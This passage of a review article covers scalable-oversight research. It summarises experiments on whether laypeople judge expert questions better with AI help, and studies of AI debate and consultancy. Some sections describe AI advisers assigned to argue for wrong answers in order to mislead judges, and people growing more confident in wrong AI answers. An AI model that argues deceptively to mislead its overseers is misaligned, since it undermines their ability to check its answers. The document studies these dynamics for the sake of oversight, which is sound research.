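Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people its two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the model's 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points where the model's answer was right, but where it was wrong they gained 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The results may differ from those of the Prolific experiment because Xu's questions were not limited to two options, so both suggestions could be false, whereas one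 of the two arguments in the Prolific experiment always supported the truth. Full debates, in which the two sides also answer each other, are a stronger test of the same idea.

Recchia and colleagues also told half of the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus if GPT-3.5 could imitate their way of questioning the model and so raise its own accuracy by 10 points on 72 new questions. Knowing about the bonus had no detectable effect on people's answers, and nobody earned it. The closest participant's method raised accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. That participant had unusually long conversations with the model, which may have helped mainly by giving it more chances to revise its answer.

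### Twenty minutes of research

It is hard to check a legal argument in seven minutes with a chatbot and no outside sources. For the second experiment, the researchers used the job site Upwork to recruit 106 British freelancers, all of whom had completed a small trial version of the task. They paid $17.50 for each of 48 questions, spread over several weeks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 correctly.

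This time, participants gave their first impression, read GPT-4's reasoning and answer, revised their probabilities, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final answer. They could not talk to GPT-4 or use other chatbots, and they knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". This set-up is a form of open consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the answer it prefers.

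Half of them also received six research questions, each marked high, medium or low priority, that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For the funeral sentence, the two high-priority questions were about the exact meanings of *klaku* and *krixa*, and a low-priority one was about idioms.

Participants with this guidance scored 73% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .19). Both groups scored slightly below the 75% they would have got by agreeing with GPT-4 every time, despite doing up to 1,700 hours of research between them (106 participants at 20 minutes a question).

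The guidance may even have lowered scores. Among the 67 people in the first wave of the experiment, those who received it scored 72%, against 74% for the others (p = .027). The gap disappeared among the 39 people in the second wave, who had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Better incentives may have removed the effect, or the second wave may have been too small to show it.

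One reason for the failure is that much of the guidance was poor. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and judged only 28 of the 72 likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer. They approved 10 of 18 for surgery but 4 of 18 for Lojban. GPT-4's priority ratings were not much help in choosing among the suggestions, since on average the specialists approved only 55% of those it had marked as high priority. Every question had at least one good suggestion, but a layperson could not easily tell which suggestions were good.

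People who received the guidance also moved less far towards GPT-4's correct answers than people who didn't, but just as far towards its wrong ones.

### Growing more confident in wrong answers

Participants' average confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose when they read the answers, and rose again after they searched online for evidence, which was meant to expose the mistakes. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

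Participants' written explanations suggest how this happened. Many took finding no evidence against the answer as support for it. One person followed all the suggested lines of research on a medical question, wrote that "no information … specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and would have been willing to give it 100%. Another could not work out the answer to a legal question and "had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

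Failing to find a contradiction is evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how thorough the search was. Suppose a person starts out 75% sure of the AI's answer, and 20 minutes of research has a 30% chance of finding evidence against the answer if it is wrong and a 5% chance of finding something that seems to contradict it if it is right. Someone who finds nothing should become about 80% sure, and someone who finds a problem should drop to about 33%. When the answer is wrong, 70% of people will find nothing and reasonably become surer of it, but average confidence should still fall from 75% to about 66%, whereas in the experiment it rose.

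Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, which is plausible, though the experiment doesn't isolate it. Some participants may have trusted GPT-4 too little at first and caught up later. The result also rests on 12 wrong answers, and the web pages a layperson finds for some of these may be misleading. A cleaner test would have other people research the same claims without knowing which one the AI favored, and compare how the two groups' confidence changed.

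Later experiments on other tasks found similar problems. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but participants still relied too much on the chatbot. Some checked its claims by asking the same chatbot. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the AI's advice was usually wrong. People with access to it almost stopped saying that they didn't know, and gave more wrong answers with more confidence. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have led them to get some questions wrong that they would otherwise have answered correctly.

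Showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict seems to help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences. Showing them only search results and relevant excerpts avoided overreliance, while adding the AI's judgment and confidence caused it.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the details false. Participants who got an AI-written explanation missed more errors than those who got the full article. Those who got three relevant passages from the article did about as well as those who got the whole text, and took less time. The researchers had told the model to justify every detail, including the false ones, so this was a severe test of explanations.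 GPT-4's reasoning about the funeral sentence resembled these explanations, since it argued for one option and offered no sources.

### Web search without the model

Ten more people answered the same 48 questions using web search but not GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. In the conversation experiment, people with help scored 16 points higher than people who could neither search nor consult a model, while the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answer without guidance scored about one point higher than people with a search engine.

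The ten people's scores varied far more than those of the people who had seen the AI's answers. The best two got 43 and 42 questions right, more than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment. The worst two got 24 and 28, fewer than almost all of those participants. The standard deviation of scores was 12 points among the ten and 4 among the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answer without guidance. Seeing GPT-4's answers probably moved people's scores closer to its own, which would help poor researchers and hold back good ones.

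Ten people are too few to establish this. Their average is uncertain by almost 9 points either way, so the true benefit of seeing GPT-4's answer could be from about −8 to +10 points. The researchers also recruited this group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, and had not preregistered it. The two top scorers may have been unusually able or determined, and might have done just as well if they had seen GPT-4's answer.

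Recchia and colleagues tried to teach a newer model, GPT-4o, to do whatever the best two were doing. They turned screen recordings into 72 written records of searches and pages read, then trained GPT-4o to produce similar records. On 362 new questions, GPT-4o did no better with these imitation searches than when it answered directly.

### Who took part, and what the scores leave out

Of the 116 people in the research experiment, including the ten without AI help, 16 reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine, 10 reported the same in law, and three had learned a constructed language. The researchers had hoped to exclude people with relevant backgrounds from the Prolific experiment, but too few of the people they had screened came back, so they opened it to others. Participants in that experiment scored 55%, so any experts among them made little difference.

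Motivation also varied. Prolific participants may have wanted to finish quickly, and at least one freelancer passed the work to someone else, which the rules allowed. But lack of effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the second wave's bonus of $15 per correct answer was large enough to matter to most people, and confidence in wrong answers still rose after research.

With only two options, a person can choose correctly because one looks wrong or the model sounded unsure, without finding the error in the model's reasoning, so the scores are limited evidence of how well people check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight research has this weakness. They assembled AI-written solutions to problems in surgery, law, Lojban and other fields, with the errors marked by experts, so that later experiments can test whether a judge finds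 the mistake.

Both models date from 2023, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors and show fewer of the contradictions that revealed GPT-3.5's errors. Recchia and colleagues say their negative results apply only to the simple methods they tried, not to scalable oversight in general.

Specialists helped prepare and check many of the questions, but no separate group of specialists took the tests, so nobody can calculate how much of the gap between unassisted non-experts and experts the assistance closed. The conversations closed 40% of that gap if experts would have scored 95% on the Prolific questions, and 64% if they would have scored 80%.

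## Crowd-worker studies on exam, graduate and frontier questions

The experiments described so far used too few models to show whether the model that scores best on its own also helps people most. Studies with hundreds of online workers can test this because different workers can answer the same questions with different models.

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues reported an early study of this kind in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022). They gave 342 Mechanical Turk workers short quizzes drawn from 30 MMLU questions, six in each of five subjects. Each worker had help from one of four models on half of the questions and no help on the rest. Workers could not use search engines. Three of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, and the fourth was AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 Jumbo.

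Workers got 69% of the questions right with the larger of two GPT-3 versions trained to follow instructions, and between 48% and 54% with the other three models. The ranking differed in some subjects. On nutrition, the smaller instruction-trained version scored lowest of the four when it answered alone, but workers who used it tied for the highest score. On US foreign policy, Jumbo scored lowest alone and the plain version of GPT-3 scored highest, but workers did better with Jumbo than with plain GPT-3.

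With six questions per subject, one question is worth 17 percentage points, so these reversals may be due to chance. Lee and colleagues say they were a minority of cases, and suggest that people used the models to look up facts more than to get direct answers. People also adapted to the model they had. One user of the plain version, which was trained only to continue text, found that typing "cancer is caused by" worked better than asking what causes cancer.

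### ChatBench

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made the same comparison with 396 MMLU questions and two chat models, GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The questions cover elementary mathematics (95), high-school mathematics (95), college mathematics (38), conceptual physics (84) and moral scenarios (84), which ask whether a person in a short story did something clearly wrong. Only the college mathematics questions require university training.

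The main study had 650 participants from Prolific, all in the United States. Each answered three questions alone and then nine with one of the models, without knowing which. About half went straight to the chatbot, while the others first tried each of the nine questions themselves. All participants earned $5, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The rules banned outside tools, and the software blocked copying and pasting, so participants had to type their questions to the chatbot. The published collection of 7,336 conversations includes two pilot studies, but the results below come from the main study.

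| Subject and model | Unaided, no web search (U) | Model alone (M) | Assisted, straight to the chatbot (A) | Assisted, own answer first (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics, GPT-4o | 78% | 99% | 92% | 90% |
| High-school mathematics, GPT-4o | 41% | 85% | 70% | 73% |
| College mathematics, GPT-4o | 28% | 73% | 52% | 52% |
| Conceptual physics, GPT-4o | 55% | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o | 73% | 72% | 79% | 78% |
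| Elementary mathematics, Llama | 81% | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| High-school mathematics, Llama | 45% | 64% | 62% | 64% |
| College mathematics, Llama | 40% | 41% | 46% | 48% |
| Conceptual physics, Llama | 46% | 62% | 67% | 73% |
| Moral scenarios, Llama | 79% | 49% | 72% | 74% |

In mathematics and physics, people who went straight to GPT-4o scored 14 to 29 points higher than unaided people but 7 to 21 points lower than GPT-4o itself. The largest shortfall was in college mathematics, where unaided people scored only 3 points above chance and so could add almost nothing from their own knowledge. People who went straight to GPT-4o scored 52% there, but would have scored about 73% if they had typed out each question in full and copied the reply. Because there were only 38 questions, the true shortfall could be anywhere from about 3 to 39 points.

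In mathematics, people using Llama did about as well as Llama alone. On moral scenarios, they beat it by 23 points or more but scored 5 to 7 points below people who had no help, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Their lead over Llama therefore shows only that people were better than the model at these questions.

The college mathematics rows also show how noisy the figures are. People were randomly assigned to the two models, yet one group scored 28% unaided and the other 40%.

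The format GPT-4o had to reply in made an even bigger difference. The table's model-alone scores come from models answering freely, as a chatbot would. Many leaderboards instead make a model reply with a single letter, which leaves it no room to work through a problem. Under that rule, and with five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's score on high-school mathematics fell from 85% to 49%. Participants scored 70% with its help, which was 15 points below the model's score when it answered freely but 21 points above its single-letter score.

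### What people asked, and what they did with the reply

Even the better of these tests poorly predicted people's accuracy with the model. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and people's accuracy with it was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been about 0.9 if people with the model had been as likely as the model to get each question right. Adding people's unaided accuracy to the prediction raised the correlation only to between 0.55 and 0.63. The gap between models was also smaller when people used them. GPT-4o alone outscored Llama alone by 25 points, but people using GPT-4o outscored people using Llama by only 5 to 9 points.

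To find out why, Chang and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-4o classify the conversations. In just 34% of them, the person restated the question almost exactly, the model answered, and the person submitted that answer. Standard tests of a model assume every conversation goes this way.

They then looked at conversations in which a person got a question wrong even though the model had answered it correctly in all 50 solo attempts. In more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the right answer in only 36%, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. So most of these people never had a correct answer to accept or reject. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first message did not closely restate the question. Often it asked something related but different, and left out information the model needed to solve the problem.

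The other 36% are cases of underreliance, in which the model gave the right answer and the person submitted a different one. Some people may have trusted their own answer more, and others may not have read the model's reply carefully.

The ban on pasting probably made people's wording worse. Chang and colleagues defend it by arguing that someone with a real question usually has it in mind, with no text to copy. That is true of a patient describing a pain, but less so of someone checking a contract or a piece of code. Participants in the 2022 experiment could paste whole questions, and they outscored the model they used. Part of the shortfall in ChatBench therefore reflects how much people were willing to type rather than how well they judge answers.

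Rewording a question sometimes helped. Chang and colleagues also examined questions that a model got right in fewer than 10% of its solo attempts but that people answered correctly while using it. The model had given the right answer in 49% of those conversations with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama. In the rest, people were right without a correct answer from the model, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

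After talking with a model, people changed many more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Among those who answered first on their own, 54% of wrong answers became right after the conversation, and 10% of right answers became wrong. While checking the pilot data for cheating, Chang and colleagues found that in 63 of 66 changes from a wrong answer to a right one, the new answer was the one the model had given. As in the earlier experiments, people improved mainly by adopting the model's answers.

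Because studies like this are expensive, Chang and colleagues also tried replacing the people with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a user. It made far fewer mistakes than real users, so its results greatly overestimated their accuracy. After the researchers trained it on some of the real conversations, the correlation between its results and real users' results on new questions rose from about 0.4 to about 0.64.

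### Are some people better at using a model?

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without the same two models. The data probably come from ChatBench, since the subjects also overlap. Most of the questions are below expert level. The analysis separately estimates each person's ability alone and with AI, adjusting for each question's difficulty.

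On this estimate, GPT-4o raised accuracy by 29 points and Llama by 23. In the ChatBench table, the average gain across the five subjects is about 20 points for GPT-4o and 8 to 12 for Llama. If both sets of figures come from the same data, much of Llama's apparent benefit comes from the statistical adjustment.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that people who were better at working out what others know and think did better with the models, but not when they worked alone. This fits the ChatBench conversations, in which many people failed because they left out information the model needed.

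Riedl and Rosas (2026) later drew a stronger conclusion from the same results in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. They point out that people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. They argue that such gains can't come from copying, so the person and the model must have produced something together that neither had separately. But "could not solve alone" only means that the model failed when given the question in one particular form. Chang and colleagues found that models often answered such questions correctly once a person had reworded them, and the person could then copy the answer. Rewording the question is a contribution, but it does not require the person to recognize a wrong answer.

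### GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam

Xu and colleagues used much harder questions. Their 2026 study includes 146 questions from GPQA Diamond and 147 from Humanity's Last Exam. It also includes puzzles, reading and fact-finding tasks, and transcripts in which people judged whether an AI was acting suspiciously. Many of the main results combine all of these, so they are only partly about expert knowledge.

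Xu and colleagues recruited 420 people from a Prolific pool with experience of checking AI output. At least three people answered each question, and the model, GPT-5-mini, answered it 20 times. The researchers took the most common answer from the people and the most common from the model. They used 40% of the questions to tune their methods and reported results on the remaining 60%, which included 88 questions from each of the two knowledge tests.

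| | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Individual laypeople | 38.3% | 9.5% |
| Majority vote of laypeople | 44.3% (39 of 88) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-5-mini alone (M) | 68.2% (60 of 88) | 19.3% (17 of 88) |
| Majority vote or GPT-5-mini correct | 78.4% (69 of 88) | 25.0% (22 of 88) |

The laypeople's scores are not truly unaided, because the instructions allowed participants to search the web and even use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Some may have asked a chatbot, although they would have had to retype the question because this study also blocked copying and pasting. Across all the tasks, participants spent an average of only about three minutes per question, compared with more than 30 minutes for GPQA's original non-experts.

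Another problem with the GPQA scores is that the correct answer was, by mistake, always the first option. Xu and colleagues checked whether this mattered by counting how often people chose the first option. The rate was 38.2% on GPQA and 20.9% on other multiple-choice tests, which they took as a sign of a modest bias. But on GPQA, choosing the first option was the same as answering correctly, so the check cannot separate people who knew the answer from people who pick the first option when unsure.

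### Routing by confidence

The study tested three ways of combining people and the model. In the simplest, they work separately, and a rule selects the model's answer when the model's confidence is above a threshold and the people's answer otherwise. Some versions also require the people to be confident. Before applying the rule, Xu and colleagues calibrated the confidence stated by both the people and the model. For example, if a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, calibration changes the 90% to 70%.

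This barely helped. On GPQA, the best rule got 61 questions right, one more than the model, and on Humanity's Last Exam it gained nothing. Across all 952 test questions, including the non-knowledge tasks, accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small.

A rule that always chose the correct answer when either the people or the model had it would have scored 77.8% on the pooled questions. Only the people were right on 85 questions, but the routing rule sent only 9 of these to people because the model's confidence in its wrong answers was too high on the other 76. Its average corrected confidence was 65% on the 85 questions and 77% on those where only the model was right. Confidence on the two sets overlapped so much that even a threshold chosen with hindsight would have scored only 69.5%.

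On GPQA, there may have been very little to gain from routing questions between the people and the model. The people were right on 9 of the 28 questions that GPT-5-mini missed, and guessing at random among four options would have given about 7. No routing rule can exploit lucky guesses, because nothing distinguishes them from unlucky ones in advance.

The GPQA results also support an assumption behind selective deference, that models do better on the questions people can answer. GPT-5-mini was right on 30 of the 39 questions that the lay majority got right (77%) and on 30 of the other 49 (61%). These rates are close to the 78% and 58% in the invented example used earlier to explain the 2022 results. However, some of the lay majority's 39 correct answers were surely guesses.

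### Showing people two answers

The other two methods give people help from the model. Xu and colleagues tried them only on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, about a tenth of the questions in most of the tests. Of these 122 test questions, 12 came from GPQA and 11 from Humanity's Last Exam.

The first method is the two-answer test from the previous section, in which 46 new participants saw the model's two most likely answers. Across all tasks, the participants' majority vote was correct on 47 of the 122 questions and the model was correct on 46, so the participants did not do meaningfully better.

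| Low-confidence questions | People without suggestions | People with two suggestions | GPT-5-mini alone (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, individual answers | 13 of 36 | 16 of 36 | – |
| GPQA, majority vote | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, individual answers | 1 of 33 | 4 of 33 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, majority vote | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

On the two knowledge tests together, the suggestions added only six correct individual answers. The difference is in the same direction as the pooled result but is far too small to show anything about expert questions.

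The gains of 17.4 points on the 46 questions where the model's main answer was right and 5.3 points on the 76 where it was wrong also pool all the tasks. Xu and colleagues interpret the gap as overreliance because only the larger gain was statistically significant, but that does not show that the two gains really differ. The difference between them is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points even if every response is treated as independent.

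People's choices are better evidence of overreliance. They adopted one of the model's two suggestions 77% of the time when its main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When it was wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were right 22% of the time, compared with 29% for those who rejected both. Adopters could still be right, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct when the first was not. On several puzzles and GPQA questions, people failed to choose the second suggestion even though it was right. Xu and colleagues think people may have fixated on the first.

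### Splitting the question into parts

In the last method, GPT-5-mini breaks a question into parts, answers each part and gives a confidence level for each answer. A person must answer any part where that confidence is below 80%, and may correct the model's other answers. GPT-5-mini then combines everything into a final answer. Because the person doesn't choose the final answer, the result measures the model's accuracy with human help, which differs from assisted accuracy elsewhere.

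On Humanity's Last Exam, the majority score rose by 18 points, from 0 to 2 of the 11 questions. One was about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other about the permeability of textiles. Xu and colleagues suggest that the parts gave people something specific to look up on subjects where they would not otherwise have known how to start. People who saw two suggested answers also got 2 of 11, according to the paper's tables, although Xu and colleagues write that no other method scored above zero on these questions.

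On GPQA, the score fell by 41.7 points, from 6 to 1 of the 12 questions. The one correct answer was to an organic chemistry problem with a sequence of reactions, which divides naturally into steps. The others required satisfying several constraints at once, for example when working out a molecule's structure from the signals it gives in a magnetic field. A layperson can't easily supply a missing step in that kind of reasoning. On some of these questions, the model rated its confidence at 90% or more on every part, left nothing for the person to answer, and still reached the wrong conclusion.

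The 42-point drop in majority-vote accuracy is probably exaggerated. The 6 correct majority votes look lucky, because individual participants got only 36% of the same questions right. Splitting the questions lowered individual accuracy by only 19 points, to 17%. Even if all five changes in the majority votes went from right to wrong, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 16. GPT-5-mini got 4 of the 12 right when it answered the questions whole, so the method may have made both the people and the model worse.

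## Human judges of AI debates

People did badly on GPQA when the model prompted them for a missing step in a chemistry problem. Recognizing a mistake that someone else has pointed out is often easier. Debate relies on this, since each of two AI models tries to show the judge the other's errors.

### Why a lie should lose

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI debaters see the question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by finding flaws in the other's case.

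The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call its central claim, that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and the judge can reach an answer they could not have found alone.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's new passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska without knowing about that service. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

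If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of attacking Bali, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali is better than Alaska. This rule keeps the debate on one line of argument. The full case for each destination, with every reply and every reply to a reply, is a tree of arguments far too large for anyone to read. But if both debaters always make their strongest move, the single branch they follow is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, someone new to the board game Go can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can see who wins when two equally strong players continue from it.

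Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical version of debate, in which a fast and reliable algorithm replaces the human judge. The algorithm alone can settle only questions it can compute quickly. With one adviser to suggest answers, it can settle any question whose answer is quick to check, a class called NP. With two debaters, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

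For example, suppose Alice overstates the number of primes below a million. The judge can't count them, but Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and whether that number is prime.

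The proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the second assumption by designing debates that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. Experiments are needed to find out whether people judge well enough and whether expert questions break down into pieces that a layperson can check. The only experiment in the 2018 paper used an image classifier as the judge.

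### Two failures with short stories

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested the simplest format, in which each side makes one argument and neither replies. Each question was about a story from QuALITY and had two possible answers. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for the answers, each supported by one to three quotations. Writers earned 10 cents when a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents when a judge chose a wrong one, so they had good reason to make false arguments convincing.

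The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look through the story. With the story alone, they got 63 to 70% right, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. With the quotations as well, they got 72 to 74%. Adding the arguments did not improve on this, as they then got 68 to 72%. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignore them.

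Neither writer had answered the other, so the researchers suspected that rebuttals were needed. They added rebuttals in a second experiment, described in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022).

One question asked what an alien ship's main concern was after it had captured some humans. The correct answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. In the first round, both writers quoted the same passage, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer argued that anyone who wants captives undamaged is probably a bounty hunter.

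In the second round, a writer attacking the incorrect answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quoted the ship's statement that its masters want to question and examine the humans. The writer attacking the correct answer could only object that it left out the masters' ill intent. The rebuttals in this debate favored the correct answer, as the central claim predicts.

Overall, the arguments and rebuttals didn't help the judges. The 16 judges, the best half of a trial group, had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone, 72.8% after also reading the arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These declines were not statistically significant. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate did not help with reading comprehension questions, but thought it might still help with highly technical ones.

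### Hiding the story from the judge

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), only the debaters could read the story. The judge saw their arguments and short quotations that the software confirmed were genuine. All 19 participants worked for New York University and served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from its debate team and six were on the research team.

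The judge began by stating how likely each of the two answers was to be correct. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the debaters took turns until the judge decided to stop. The judge could ask questions, comment and update the probabilities. Each turn allowed 750 characters, and debaters could use up to 250 of them for quotations.

A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. With no extra rounds, a judge who was certain of the correct answer would score 0, one who gave it a 50% chance would score −1, and one who gave it a 5% chance would score below −4. Confident mistakes therefore lowered the score far more than hesitant ones.

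For comparison, Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The researchers have the adviser argue for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, without telling the judge which. The adviser gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge can see as much text per round as in a debate.

| Who argued | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with consultancy |
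|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

When humans argued, judges were 10 percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = .04). With GPT-4, the two methods did about equally well, largely because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 also debated badly, rarely engaging with its opponent's points, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

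In about half of the human consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A debate has an opponent who can produce that evidence, but in 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater left out something important. In a quarter of them, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

Judges were also too confident. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. Their average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, where they would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping.

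The comparison was not fully controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop consultancy until June, and the participants changed in the meantime. The p-value also assumes that the sessions were independent, although the same few people judged many of them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then found a similar advantage with AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model, write 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy chose the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words. Again, the judges could not see the story but could trust the certified quotations. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions best.

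Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly when they saw only the question and its two possible answers, 78% with consultancy, and 88% with debate. Tests with AI judges suggested that judges become more accurate when debaters are more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants are.

### What changed between the failures and the successes

The successful experiments compared debate with a weaker baseline. In both studies by Parrish and colleagues, the comparison group had the story and the quotations and scored around 74%, so the arguments had to add something to that evidence. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges had neither, so part of the 28-point gain in that study probably came from the quotations alone.

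In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even though they had seen less of the story by the end (an average of 3.5%, compared with 5.8%). Human consultants quoted slightly more text per round than the two debaters did together, and their sessions lasted longer. The amount quoted therefore cannot explain debate's advantage, which seems to have come from having someone with the opposite interest choose some of the quotations.

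The exchanges were also more flexible. Parrish and colleagues' judges read finished texts, while Michael and colleagues' judges could ask about whatever puzzled them and continue until they were satisfied. The debaters also had more experience or, in Khan and colleagues' study, could discard 15 weaker drafts. Because these changes occurred together, the four studies can't show how much each contributed.

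Michael and colleagues estimate that a reader of the story could score at most 92.5%. By that estimate, their human debates closed 80% of the gap between guessing and the maximum score, and their human consultancies closed 56%. As in other tests on QuALITY, though, the judges lacked only information, so they could understand any passage a debater quoted. Michael and colleagues say it is unclear how far their result extends to larger gaps in knowledge or reasoning. They also note that their judges started with no strong opinions, which is unusual for questions that aren't about fiction.

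### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as a subject on which people had strong opinions. They used 121 claims about it from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. From 650 candidates, they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones.

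Judges first decided whether a claim was true or false. They then spent three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing an assigned side, and that side was correct about half the time. Judges could question the models, which could cite scientific sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
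|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both judges with mainstream views and skeptics. After correcting for guessing, that is an increase from knowing about 26% of the answers to about 40%. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that debate's lead over consultancy was largest among the mainstream judges, at about 15 points. It was larger for them because consultancy lowered their accuracy and raised the skeptics', and this difference between the groups could be due to chance.

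Debate also brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than the baseline.

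### Ten unfamiliar topics

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, lab-grown embryo models and exascale computing. For each topic, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Domain experts did not check the statements.

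Participants came from Prolific and agreed not to look anything up. Some chose the statement that seemed true, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debaters could use up to 100 words per turn and had no certified quotations. Other participants questioned a single copy of the model, which argued for an assigned statement.

In a debate about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, one debater defended the true statement that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The other defended the false statement that the country paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the technology was not viable. In the first round, the first debater said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that the 1973 ban had kept it off profitable routes across America. The second replied that you cannot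 ban something that "doesn't functionally exist."

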